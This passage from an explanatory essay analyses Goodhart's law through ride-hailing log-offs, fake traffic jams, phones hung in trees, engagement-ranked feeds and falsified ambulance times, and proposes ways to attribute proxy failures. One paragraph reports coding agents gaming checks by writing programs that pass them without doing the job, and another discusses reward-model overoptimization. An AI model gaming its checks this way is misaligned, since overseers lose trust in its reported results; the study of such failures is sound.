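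Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) looked for this behaviour in price data in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*. They recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas over less than four weeks in 2019. At Reagan airport, the surge fee jumped repeatedly in the late evening, with no apparent relation to the number of seats on arriving planes.

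They also modelled the drivers' choice as a game between two drivers who compete for an average of one to two customers. If only one driver goes offline, the fare rises, but the other driver gets the first customer. If both go offline, the fare rises further and they share the customers equally when they return. The table applies their formulas to a basic fare of $10 and a maximum surge fee of $5, assuming that higher fares don't deter any riders.

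| Average customers | Each driver, both online | One offline: online driver / offline driver | Each driver, both offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $10.83 / $2.17 | $9.00 |
| 1.6 | $8.00 | $11.88 / $7.13 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $12.22 / $9.78 | $13.50 |

With 1.2 customers, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma: both would earn more by going offline together, but each earns more by staying online whatever the other does, so they stay online. With 1.6 customers, a driver earns more by going offline only if the other does too, so they have to trust each other. With 1.8 customers, each driver earns more by going offline whatever the other does.

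Prices followed a pattern similar to Reagan airport's at several other locations, including some in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. Schröder and colleagues consider gaming a likely explanation at these locations but acknowledge that the prices do not prove it. A full train arriving at a station could also cause a short surge, and Reagan was the only location where they had both a measure of demand and reports of drivers logging off.

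Drivers who log off together to raise the price may not gain in the long run. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) models a market in which new drivers keep arriving and the price adjusts gradually. Going offline when the price is low and returning when it is high can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning no driver would do better by acting differently alone. But drivers accumulate while they wait, and when they all return, the price starts to fall. Some earn more than the normal price, and many others earn less. If the market is dense enough, drivers as a group earn less than they would without the log-offs, because they also spend more time waiting. Riders as a group may pay less too, though nobody can get a car at any price during a log-off.

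After the reports from Reagan airport, Lyft said it could deactivate drivers who tampered with surge pricing (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*). Another response was a cap on the surge fee, but Schröder and colleagues think caps are ineffective and could even encourage log-offs where high fares would otherwise drive many riders away. In the example, lowering the maximum fee from $5 to $2 would keep both drivers online at 1.8 customers. But at 2 customers, drivers would earn more by going offline under any cap above zero, because both are sure of a customer.

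A driver acting alone can also exploit surge pricing by choosing which trips to accept. If the company triples all fares, an $8 trip pays $16 extra and a $40 trip pays $80 extra, so drivers have a reason to turn down short rides. Yu and colleagues cite research that found adding an amount to the fare gives drivers better incentives than multiplying it.

### Phones in a handcart and phones in trees

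Google Maps estimates traffic from the speed and number of phones on a street. According to NDTV, many slow phones turn a street red on the map, and the app then recommends other routes. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin and the streets behind him turned from green to red on the map.

NDTV pointed out at the time that the video could have been fake. Weckert later said in a newspaper interview, which Android Authority summarised, that every phone had its own SIM card and was using Google Maps to navigate. The jam appeared only while the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty. If a car passed at normal speed, the map showed normal traffic again.

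This last detail suggests that Google did not simply average the phones' speeds. With 99 phones at 4 km/h and one car at 50 km/h, the average would be about 4.5 km/h, which would still indicate a jam. Google may have given the fastest vehicles more weight, or discounted phones moving at walking pace once it had better data. On a busy road, a prankster would therefore have to slow the real traffic too.

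Weckert wanted to show that simple tricks can defeat complex systems, and he gained mainly publicity. Nobody seems to have measured how many drivers the false jam diverted. Google replied that it loved creative uses of its maps, "whether via car or cart or camel". It had not contacted him directly, according to Android Authority.

That same year, some couriers in the Chicago area gamed Amazon Flex, an app that offers delivery jobs to people with their own cars. Amazon wanted fast deliveries, so the app favoured drivers whose phones were close to the pickup point. Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted* describes how someone hung phones in trees outside delivery stations and branches of Whole Foods, Amazon's supermarket chain. The system could locate a phone to within about 20 feet, so a phone in a tree by the door received offers before drivers parked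 a block away. Participating drivers had linked their own phones to the ones in the trees and waited nearby.

Much of the gain probably went to the organiser. Roberts (2020), in *The bizarre reason Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees*, reports an estimate from a person familiar with the scheme that an intermediary took $8 of the $18 hourly pay, leaving the drivers $10. Some drivers may have accepted this because they lacked the documents for the job. Honest drivers lost work, but no figures exist for how much. Customers may have lost little, since the drivers in the scheme were nearby.

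A few days after the first report, drivers in several cities said they were getting offers even when they were several miles from a store. The phones near one Chicago store had disappeared. Amazon did not say whether it had changed anything. One possible fix was a dead zone around each store where phones got no offers, but this would give jobs to drivers further away and slow deliveries.

### Creators and engagement

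Social media companies choose what to show each user largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies or time spent watching. The goal, at least for users, is content they are glad to have seen. Good content attracts engagement, but so do misleading headlines and angry posts.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model how creators respond. Each creator decides how much quality and how many tricks to put into a post. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks, and they leave if a post is worth less to them than doing something else. In a simple version with two creators and identical users:

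- engagement = quality + tricks
- benefit to the user = quality − tricks + 1
- cost to the creator = quality + γ · tricks

Here γ, the cost of a unit of tricks, is less than 1. The platform recommends the post with the most engagement among those whose benefit is not negative, and that post's creator earns 1.

Tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement, so creators use as many as users will tolerate. A post with no quality can contain 1 unit of tricks before users leave, and each extra unit of quality makes room for one more unit of tricks. Better posts therefore contain more clickbait. In equilibrium, each creator picks a total cost at random between 0 and 1, because a creator who spends an amount c then wins with probability c and breaks even at every level. These averages follow for the recommended post:

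| How the platform ranks posts | Quality | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks are free | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, γ = 0.1 | 0.52 | less than 0.01 |
| By engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |

Users would be better off with random recommendations than with engagement ranking. The posts would have no quality, but creators would have no reason to add tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this can happen more generally. They also prove the odd result in the first three rows, that average quality falls as tricks become more expensive. This happens because competition determines how much creators spend, so more expensive tricks leave less for quality.

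The empirical evidence for the model is weaker. Immorlica and colleagues studied a set of Twitter posts, using anger as the measure of tricks and favorites as the measure of quality. They found that angrier posts had more favorites, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-based feed. But favorites are themselves a form of engagement, so anger could raise them without any difference in quality.

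These posts came from an experiment that measured how Twitter's ranking changed which existing posts users saw. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts in the engagement-based feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these posts, with the two feeds mixed in random order. The table shows the differences between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

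| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Whether users wanted to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Whether users wanted to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Both feeds drew on posts written under the same ranking, so the differences came from Twitter's ranking selecting angrier posts, not from creators adapting during the study. Any anger that creators had already learned to add would appear in both feeds, so the comparison leaves it out. Milli and colleagues note that the long-term effect could therefore be larger than their figures. Twitter gained from the ranking, which increased the time people spent on the site in its internal experiments. Twitter also let users switch to the chronological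 feed.

*CHASE* (2026) separates the two effects in the opposite way, by keeping the ranking fixed and letting the content change. In this simulation, one language model ranked documents, a second repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. Over successive rounds in six subject areas, the features that the ranking rewarded became less closely related to quality. Control experiments separated this effect from the effect of rewriting itself. The creators were language models, and the results varied considerably between subject areas, so the size of the effect among human creators is unknown.

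### Which kind of gaming is it?

Manheim and Garrabrant classify gaming as Campbell's law if the agent already had its own aims, and as a cobra effect if the designer's reward prompted the gaming. They call a cobra effect non-causal if the agent only selects among available options.

| Behaviour | Kind of gaming | Variant the agent exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Staff change recorded ambulance times | Normal cobra effect | Causal (metric manipulation) |
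| Drivers log off together | Normal cobra effect | Causal (intermediary) |
| Drivers pick only long trips during a surge | Non-causal cobra effect | Extremal |
| Weckert pulls a cart of phones | Campbell's law | Causal (intermediary) |
| Couriers hang phones in trees | Normal cobra effect | Causal (intermediary) |
| Creators add clickbait or anger | Normal cobra effect | Causal (metric manipulation) |

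In the three intermediary cases, people control a device that stands between the real situation and the metric. A driver who turns off the app is still in the parking lot, and the street is still empty when the map shows a jam. Drivers who pick long trips don't alter any measurement. The fare roughly matches the effort of a trip at ordinary prices but not at triple fares, and these drivers choose the trips with the largest mismatch.

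Weckert's case differs from the others because Google offered no reward for slow phones. His method does not quite match the Campbell model, in which the agent selects states instead of changing them. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that an agent could get the same effect by changing causes, and they doubt that the difference matters.

The phones in trees are a borderline case. Amazon used distance to choose a driver quickly, not to reward drivers for being close, and in that respect the scheme resembles Campbell's law. But a driver who appears closer gets paid work, so distance still acts as an incentive.

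Twitter's ranking can go wrong even when nobody games it. If engagement were the user's preference plus independent, normally distributed noise, ranking by engagement would still raise the average preference for the posts shown. That average did rise very slightly across all posts, but it fell for political posts, so the error in the metric must depend on the content. Anger probably raises engagement and makes users like a post less, which fits the extremal variant better than the regressional one.

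### Secrecy and disclosure

Designers can try to prevent gaming by hiding the metric, since the agent in the Campbell model acts after learning it, but people who depend on a platform often work out its rules. The Flex couriers knew or guessed that distance mattered. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) reviews studies in which Uber drivers inferred hidden rules from clues and tests and shared what they learned. A public service can hardly keep its targets secret if it wants voters to judge the results.

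The European Union is also limiting what platforms can keep secret from the workers they employ or contract. A directive that member states had to put into national law by December 2026 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their automated decisions, how much each one matters and how a worker's behaviour affects those decisions. Platforms do not have to publish exact formulas.

Wang and Fielbaum simulated the effect of such disclosure on a Manhattan ride-hailing company with 500 drivers. Each driver was a language model with the sole aim of maximising its net income. The company offered idle drivers money to move to areas where it needed them. Drivers declined about 80 percent of these offers when they did not know the rules and about 25 percent when they knew them.

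Disclosure cost the company 3.7 percent of its profit if it sent drivers to places where it had just lost customers, but nothing if it sent them where it forecast demand. Under the first policy, when only some drivers in a market used a language model, those drivers took fares from the ones who simply obeyed. Under the second, they mostly served passengers whom the company would otherwise have lost.

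The simulation does not cover the collective log-offs at Reagan airport. Its drivers had no memory and decided separately, so they could not learn to cooperate over many nights. It does show that hiding a rule can make honest cooperation harder, because drivers who don't understand an offer tend to refuse it.

Immorlica and colleagues suggest that openness could improve content by making tricks easier, which raises average quality. But in the two-creator example, making tricks easier by lowering γ from 0.5 to 0 raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67 while the user's benefit falls from 0.08 to 0. The extra tricks cancel out the extra quality, so this is a poor argument for openness if the goal is to help users.

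### Audits and randomisation

Audits exposed the false ambulance times, but that alone did not stop them. Inspectors had named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, yet its control room was still altering times up to three years later, although the service had changed its leadership at least twice in the meantime. A later audit counted nearly 600 changed category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Bevan and Hamblin argue that a system with strong rewards must include independent checks from the start.

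Checking random calls against phone and vehicle records takes little work. In the trust with 60 altered times among 1,000 calls, a random sample of 20 would have about a 71 percent chance of including at least one altered call. Bunching makes altered calls easier to find. If staff moved all 60 into the last ten seconds before the limit, where an honest log would have about 13 calls, a random sample of two calls from those ten seconds would include an altered one 97 percent of the time. A late clock would show up in almost any call checked, provided that the phone company's records are accurate.

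An audit can also compare the metric with the goal. Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording how often patients' circulation returns after their hearts stop. If response times improve and this rate does not, somebody should find out why. Outcomes are harder to record than times because only the hospital knows what happens to a patient after the journey. The National Audit Office makes this point about the broader indicators introduced in 2011.

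Randomising the limit would make small changes to recorded times less useful. If, after the year ended, the government picked a random ambulance response limit between 7 and 9 minutes, changing a time from 8:30 to 7:59 would help in only about 26 percent of cases, whereas it always helps with a fixed limit of 8 minutes. A recorded time of 6:59 would still meet any limit in that range, so random limits work best together with checks on the records.

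Randomising the decision itself can prevent gaming but make the platform work worse. If recommendations were random, the creators in the example would have no reason to use tricks or to make anything good. If a dispatcher gave jobs to random drivers, putting phones in trees would be pointless, but drivers would have longer trips to the store.

### Changing the reward

Weaker rewards reduce the temptation to cheat, but they can also reduce effort. Wales had the same 8-minute target as England but no star ratings. When its service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered the share of calls it had to reach in time to 65 percent and then to 60, and the service missed those targets too. Scotland's service, also without star ratings, reached fewer than 60 percent of category A calls in time. Bevan and Hamblin attribute England's better results to the threat to reputations, though they add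 that the threat to chief executives' jobs may have contributed.

A narrow reward can also move the problem to another organisation. English hospitals had to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until they were confident of meeting that limit, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Shared targets, like the one for stroke patients, give hospitals and ambulance services a reason to avoid this.

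For ride-hailing, Yu and colleagues propose a minimum price, which gives drivers less reason to go offline and wait for a higher one. As a rule of thumb, they suggest the price at which demand would be twice its level in the best steady state. If 100 riders an hour request trips at the normal price of $15 and 200 would do so at $10, the minimum would be $10. They prove that this prevents stable price cycles in their model. Unlike Lyft's threat of deactivation, a minimum price does not require the company to prove that drivers acted together. Wang and Fielbaum's review also mentions bonuses and "freeze periods" as remedies for coordinated log-offs.

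Social media companies could reward what users say they want instead of what they click on. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-ranking about 20 posts for each user by what that user said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it left out posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show users more posts from their own side. The posts came from a time when Twitter ranked by engagement, so creators had had no chance to adapt to the new ranking.

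## Which variant dominates in each setting?

A designer who has time to fix only one problem needs to know which variant does the most damage. A variant *dominates* if it accounts for the largest share of the gap between the result the proxy predicted and the actual result. If an app predicts that a route will save a driver 8 minutes and it saves 1, the gap is 7 minutes.

In a series of essays responding to Demski's distinction between selection and control, David Manheim argued that regressional and extremal effects matter most in selection, and causal effects matter most in control.

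### Manheim's claim

Manheim's main example is a rocket. Engineers first search through designs and flight paths on a computer, which is selection. A search for the path that needs the least fuel may return a slingshot around the sun that would kill the astronauts, because the score leaves out heat.

In flight, a guidance system takes over, and the problem becomes one of control. The system only has to keep the rocket near a path the engineers have already chosen, which leaves less room for regressional error. But it cannot go back and try again. If one of its actions unexpectedly changes the rocket or its surroundings, it keeps steering by a model that no longer applies.

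Manheim allowed for exceptions. Test launches are part of selection, but enough of them could leave debris in space that endangers later tests, which is a causal effect. In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, an essay in the series, he also pointed out that causal failures need little optimisation. Trying to fill a cup to the very top may spill the water, which is an extremal failure, while moving the cup against a wall to catch more water may break it even when it is half empty, which is a causal failure.

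### Demski's objection

Demski commented that it might make the most sense to apply Goodhart's law only to selection, perhaps with an exception for the causal variant. A search computes a score for each option, which people can compare with what they want. A thermostat computes no such score, so people have to infer its goal from its behaviour or from the reason someone built it, and it is unclear what to compare with what. *Selection vs Control* adds that a controller takes only one path, so to judge how well it optimises, people must first decide what else it could have done.

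Demski expected a controller to contain an explicit goal only if it planned its actions by searching. Goodhart's law would then apply to the search. He thought causal failures, too, might be errors in the model such a planner uses.

Manheim agreed that over-optimisation works differently in control, but thought the parallels were worth studying and that causal failures were especially important there. Both men described their ideas as tentative. Demski then partly withdrew his claim that the categories do not apply to controllers, saying only that applying them is more complicated.

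The designer's purpose largely answers the objection for the systems discussed so far. The people who install a thermostat want a comfortable room, and the thermostat acts on a reading. Anyone with a second thermometer can compare that reading with the room's temperature, whether or not the thermostat has a goal.

### Testing the claim

Manheim's claim fits a controller with a noisy sensor poorly. In the earlier example, an engineer who trusts the sensor and fully corrects every error expects the room to be off by about 1 degree, but it is off by 2.24 degrees. Sensor noise causes the whole gap, so the regressional variant dominates.

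The claim looks stronger if one counts lost correlations instead of lost performance. In Kennaway's simulations, feedback erased the correlation between a controller's output and the variable it controlled, but the controller still worked well, so the causal effect added nothing to the gap. Causal effects harm control when control depends on the lost correlation, as it does in adaptive controllers, which learn from the data they produce.

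The room's actual error also has to be compared with the right predicted error. With the best gain, the room's typical error is 1.60 degrees, but the typical reading is 2.56 degrees away from the set temperature because the readings include sensor noise. An engineer who predicted the room's error from the logged readings would find that the room does better than predicted.

Route choice for a single vehicle is a selection problem, and one car hardly changes the traffic, so only regressional and extremal effects remain. The regressional effect, here the optimizer's curse, occurs on almost every trip. Extremal failures are rarer but worse. A false shortcut that adds an hour to one trip in 100 raises the average gap by only 0.6 minutes, but the average hides how severe the failure is for a driver who arrives at a collapsed bridge.

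Mass navigation is a control system only when viewed as a whole. Each route search is selection, but the advice changes the traffic that the app measures, so the app is part of a control loop. When many drivers follow the advice on busy roads, the causal effect can be larger than those of the other variants. It doesn't always erase the benefit of the advice, and Google Maps users still saved time in the Salt Lake City simulation by Arora and colleagues.

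Manheim left the adversarial variant out to keep the discussion simple, so his claim does not cover platforms that people game for money.

How much using a proxy changes what it measures seems to be a better guide to the dominant variant than the label "selection" or "control". This is a judgement, but it explains why the same algorithm can have mainly regressional errors with one user and mainly causal errors with a million. A commenter on Manheim's essay similarly warned that a technique may lack the flaws its category suggests and have others instead, and recommended such categories mainly for brainstorming about what could go wrong.

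### Dividing a gap of seven minutes

In this invented example, a navigation app tells drivers in a busy city that its recommended routes will save them an average of 8 minutes compared with their usual ones. The company then tests this promise in four steps.

| Test | Average saving | Loss at this step | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app's promise | 8.0 minutes | | |
| Fresh data on the same routes | 5.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Regressional |
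| A lone test car | 4.5 minutes | 1.0 minute | Extremal |
| All advised drivers follow the app | 1.5 minutes | 3.0 minutes | Causal |
| False reports added | 1.0 minute | 0.5 minutes | Adversarial |

The app chose these routes partly because errors in its speed data happened to make them look faster than they were. Fresh data have new errors that did not influence the choice, so the estimate falls to 5.5 minutes.

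The test car then drives the routes while nobody else follows the advice. It saves only 4.5 minutes because the search has found narrow back streets where the app's model underestimates the time lost at junctions. This error is negligible on the main roads that supplied most of the model's data.

When all advised drivers take the same back streets, they slow each other down and the saving drops to 1.5 minutes. Some residents also report jams that do not exist, which sends drivers on longer routes and cuts the saving by another half minute.

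The causal variant dominates here, accounting for 3.0 of the 7.0 minutes, or 43 percent. The adversarial share is the number of minutes that disappear when the false reports stop, regardless of how those reports cause harm. This definition is necessary because, as Manheim and Garrabrant explain, hostile agents work through the other three mechanisms.

The variant that causes the largest share of the gap is not always the most useful one to fix. Demski and Garrabrant think the regressional variant is the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. If the app corrected every estimate equally, it would predict a saving of 5.5 minutes instead of 8. That would close more than a third of the gap, but no driver would get home sooner. Spreading drivers over several routes could save them time.

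### Why the order of the tests matters

The company could also have added the false reports before letting other drivers follow the app. Suppose the lone test car's saving then drops from 4.5 to 2.5 minutes because a false report keeps it off a fast, empty street. When the other drivers join, the saving falls to 1.0 minute, as before.

| Variant | Crowding tested first | False reports tested first | Average of both orders |
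|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Extremal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Causal | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

The total is 7 minutes in each column, but the dominant variant changes from causal to regressional. The two effects overlap because a false report about a street does little harm if the street is already full of other app users.

Banks have the same problem when they explain a wrong forecast. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) gives an example. A model predicts that a company will sell 16 units at $2 each, for $32, but the company sells 10 at $1, for $10. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 gap to the price and $6 to the volume. Correcting the volume first attributes $12 to the volume and $10 to the price.

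*Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) points out that neither order is mathematically preferable. A common solution is to average each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory. In the sales example, this attributes $13 to the price and $9 to the volume. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to explain why a machine-learning model performs worse in a new environment. It notes that some changes in the data can improve performance, so a share can be negative. In navigation, this would happen if the app drew other drivers away from the road a user was on.

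The table averages only two orders. A full average over four variants would require results for all 16 combinations of effects: the promise, the final outcome and 14 others. A second paper, *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026), warns that every combination must be both possible to run and meaningful. This is a serious limit for the four variants, because the company could replay old false reports while only one car follows the app, but residents would have no reason to send such reports if nobody followed it.

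Mei and Lin recommend treating factors that depend on each other as one. The company would then report a joint loss of 3.5 minutes from other people's reactions to the app, and this figure is the same in both orders. But grouping the factors makes the joint share the largest by definition, and the company can no longer tell from the result whether to spread out the traffic or check the reports.

Another option is to report the overlap separately. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares such an overlap to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit the drink to whichever was added last. In the navigation example, the loss is 3.0 minutes from crowding alone, 2.0 from false reports alone, and 3.5 from both together, so the overlap is 1.5 minutes.

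### What data each test needs

**Independent remeasurement** separates the regressional share of the loss from the rest. The two sets of data must have independent errors, as with the split trip records in route choice. If both come from the same faulty sensor, the company will wrongly attribute the loss to a later step.

**Varying the search pressure** shows whether the loss between fresh data and the test car is extremal. The company could have the app choose from 3, 30 and 300 candidate routes and test-drive the routes it picks. If the test car loses a minute even on routes picked at random, the model has an ordinary calibration fault, but if the loss appears only in wide searches, optimisation is responsible. Unusually extreme scores or inputs are better signs of strong pressure than a long computing time, which, as *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* notes, may only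 mean that the search is inefficient.

**Randomised adoption** measures the causal share. Assigning individual drivers at random is not enough, since advised and unadvised drivers share the same roads. Cornacchia and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their simulations and expect it to lead them to underestimate the differences between the two groups. The ten-city trial by Arora and Kreidieh avoided it by switching whole cities at a time, but it compared two versions of the app rather than the app with no app. To find the 3.0 minutes in the example, the company would have to withhold its advice from almost everyone on some days, and it would probably be reluctant to do so.

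**Comparing results before and after people learn the metric** can reveal gaming, but the evidence is weak because other things change at the same time. It is better to vary who knows the rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment that did this with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if it classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the classification rule. Disclosure reduced the accuracy of standard prediction rules by 23 percent on average. For a rule that accounted for how easily people could fake each behaviour, the loss was about 8 percent.

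A navigation company would find this harder. Residents already know that reporting a jam diverts traffic, so it may be too late to measure how they behaved before they knew. Drivers also talk to each other, so a rule disclosed to half a city will soon reach the other half.

All four tests need many trips, because each share is a difference between two averages. If the time saved varies between trips with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the company uses 400 separate trips for each average, the standard error of each average is 0.25 minutes. Comparing the causal share with the regressional share involves four averages, so the standard error of the comparison is 0.5 minutes, as large as the difference between the two shares (3.0 and 2.5 minutes). With 1,600 trips per average, the standard error of the comparison would be 0.25 minutes. Trips on the same day share weather and traffic, so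 the company would also need trips from many days.

### Studies that separate the variants

No published study appears to have measured all four shares in one system. The closest is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which separates two of them by fitting a curve. A language model wrote n answers to a prompt, and a proxy grader picked the one it scored highest. A larger grader, which stood in for human judgement, then provided the true score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. The true score followed the formula

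true score = αd − βd²,

where α and β depend on the proxy grader. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The proxy score rose roughly in a straight line, say by s for each unit of d. The gap between the proxy score and the true score is therefore about

(s − α)d + βd².

The paper interprets s − α as the regressional effect and attributes β mostly to the extremal one. On this reading, the regressional share is larger when d is below (s − α)/β, and the extremal share is larger above that value. Going from 10 answers to 60,000 multiplies the regressional loss by 2.7 and the extremal loss by 7.1. Widening the search alone can therefore change which variant dominates within a single system.

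This division depends on how the curve is interpreted. A straight line did not fit the proxy scores well, and the researchers expected causal effects to look like regressional ones, so s − α could include both. The division does not cover the adversarial variant, because the researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the grader. Fresh data on the selected answers would test the interpretation more directly.

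Coding agents have since learned to exploit the checks on their work. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* classifies 2,243 recorded attempts as extremal because the agent wrote a program that passed the checks without doing the job. Counts of labelled cases like this one show how common a kind of failure is, but not what share of the lost quality it causes.

Combining the designs of the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues and the *CHASE* simulation could separate the platform's own selection from gaming on social media. But the two studies used different systems and measures, so their results cannot be added together.

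### A comparison of settings

The dominant variants in this table are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections, since nobody has measured each variant's share directly. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that the variant dominates, which is often weaker than the evidence that it occurs.

| Setting | Likely dominant variant | What could change this | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
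| Controller with a noisy sensor | Regressional | A set value outside the sensor's range (extremal) | Strong in theory, with support from one factory |
| Controller that plans with a learned model | Extremal | More randomness in the model, or better data where the search goes | Moderate: a clear experiment in one video game |
| Adaptive controller | Causal | Regular test signals | Moderate: proofs that bursts can happen, but little on how often |
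| Route choice for one vehicle | Regressional on average, extremal on the worst trips | Road closures or frequent map errors (extremal) | Moderate: good theory, but field data mix several causes |
| Mass navigation in heavy traffic | Causal | Few users, spare road capacity, or forecasts that allow for the app's own effect | Moderate: many simulations and one large field trial |
| Dispatch and response-time targets with strong rewards | Adversarial | Independent checks or weaker rewards | Moderate for ambulances, weak for drivers and couriers |
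| Ranking posts by engagement | Extremal in the short run, possibly adversarial later | Ranking by what users say they want | Weak: no study measures both effects on one platform |

The rows on noisy sensors and route choice assume errors without heavy tails. Rare large errors that the designer has never seen would increase the share due to extremal Goodhart.

For mass navigation, spare road capacity may matter as much as the number of users. Cornacchia and colleagues found that in light traffic, emissions in Milan fell almost steadily as more drivers used a navigation service, by up to 11 percent at full adoption. If travel times behave the same way, the causal variant's share could be close to zero at night and the largest of the four at rush hour, even with the same app and drivers.

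## Are the four variants exhaustive?

The comparison of settings assumes that every failure fits at least one of the four labels. Even if that is true, a failure could fit several labels, and two people could label the same failure differently. A fifth class called "other" would make the list exhaustive but no more useful.

The four-way list is still the usual reference. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites it among the standard work on proxies. Manheim and Garrabrant did not present it as final, and they noted that the variants often occur together. But Manheim later referred to the "completeness" of the list for a designer who acts alone, in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

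A simple argument supports him. If the designer's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal, the effect is causal. If the designer only chooses among options and the relationship they relied on still holds for the chosen ones, the remaining gap is noise and the effect is regressional. If the relationship no longer holds for those options, the effect is extremal. But the argument assumes that optimisation caused the gap and that nobody else was involved.

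It is harder to establish whether different people would classify the same case the same way. One commenter on the forum LessWrong tried to classify a case in which agreement is taken as a sign of being right, but powerful people win more arguments because others give in to them. The commenter called this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and invited readers to argue for extremal. Another reader gave an empty email inbox as an example of the regressional variant, since a filter that deletes all incoming mail would produce one. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, that is metric manipulation, a causal effect.

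Garrabrant used the human taste for sugar as an example of the extremal variant. The taste evolved when sugar was scarce and went along with good nutrition. A commenter objected that extrapolating beyond familiar conditions is not Goodhart's law, and wanted to reserve the term for cases like artificial sweeteners, which break the link between sweetness and calories. Garrabrant replied that the sugar case counts because people left the familiar range by optimising for sugar.

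These are anecdotes, and nobody appears to have measured agreement properly. Suppose two people each sort 100 failures and agree on the label for 70. If both use the same label for 40 percent of cases and each of the other three for 20 percent, chance alone would produce 28 matches. They agreed on 42 of the 72 possible matches beyond chance, or 58 percent.

### Does regressional error belong on the list?

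Another critic on the same forum argued that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law. Taller basketball players are better on average, even among the very tall. A coach who picks by height will miss the best player. But height was already an imperfect measure and is no worse at the upper end, so its relationship with skill has not collapsed.

The depot example shows where the two sides differ. The correlation between estimated and real savings is 0.89 across all candidate rounds but only 0.53 among the 1 percent with the highest estimates. Yet the regression line is the same in both cases, with each extra minute of estimated saving bringing an average of 0.8 minutes of real saving. The critic knew that correlations fall in this way but doubted that Garrabrant meant this.

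The critic considered either dropping the regressional variant and keeping the other three, or widening the law to say that optimising a goal through an imperfect proxy often fails. The wider law might count only failures beyond unavoidable error. The critic preferred this restricted version because "Goodhart" suggests that something unexpected has gone wrong.

Some regressional cases pass even that test. When the software's estimates are noisier for back roads than for main roads, ranking routes by raw estimates picks too many back roads. A designer who knows how noisy each estimate is can avoid this loss. When all estimates are equally noisy, the critic has the better argument, because the software makes the right choice even though its forecast is wrong. That is a weak reason to remove the label, since people also rely on the forecast, but such cases have little in common with the collapse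 Goodhart described.

Results don't always fall short of an imperfect proxy, either. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the proxy's error to depend on the goal. If the depot's software reported only 70 percent of each round's true saving, plus noise with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, a round with an estimated saving of 20 minutes would save 21.5 minutes on average.

### Other agents, hostile or not

The critic also complained that the adversarial variant covers too much, and that it is defined by who acts while the other variants are defined by statistics or causes. Mixing the two kinds of definition makes it hard to show that the variants are separate or that they cover every case. The critic later accepted the mixture as perhaps the best anyone can do, but still wanted to divide the adversarial variant further.

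One proposed division separates incentives whose reward peaks in the wrong place from those whose reward peaks in the right place but pushes people the wrong way nearby. The critic's example is a tax of 10 percent on incomes up to a limit and 15 percent on the whole of any larger income. If the limit is $50,000, someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, while someone who earns $51,000 keeps $43,350.

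Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already described the adversarial variant as less clear than the others. He also pointed to his later work on failures involving several agents, in which he concluded that every such failure is a single-agent failure set off by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He admitted that he had cleared up less of the confusion than he had hoped.

In his reply, he concedes most of the point about mixed definitions. If other agents only trigger the same three mechanisms, "adversarial" identifies who triggers a mechanism rather than which mechanism it is, and it would be cleaner to record the two separately.

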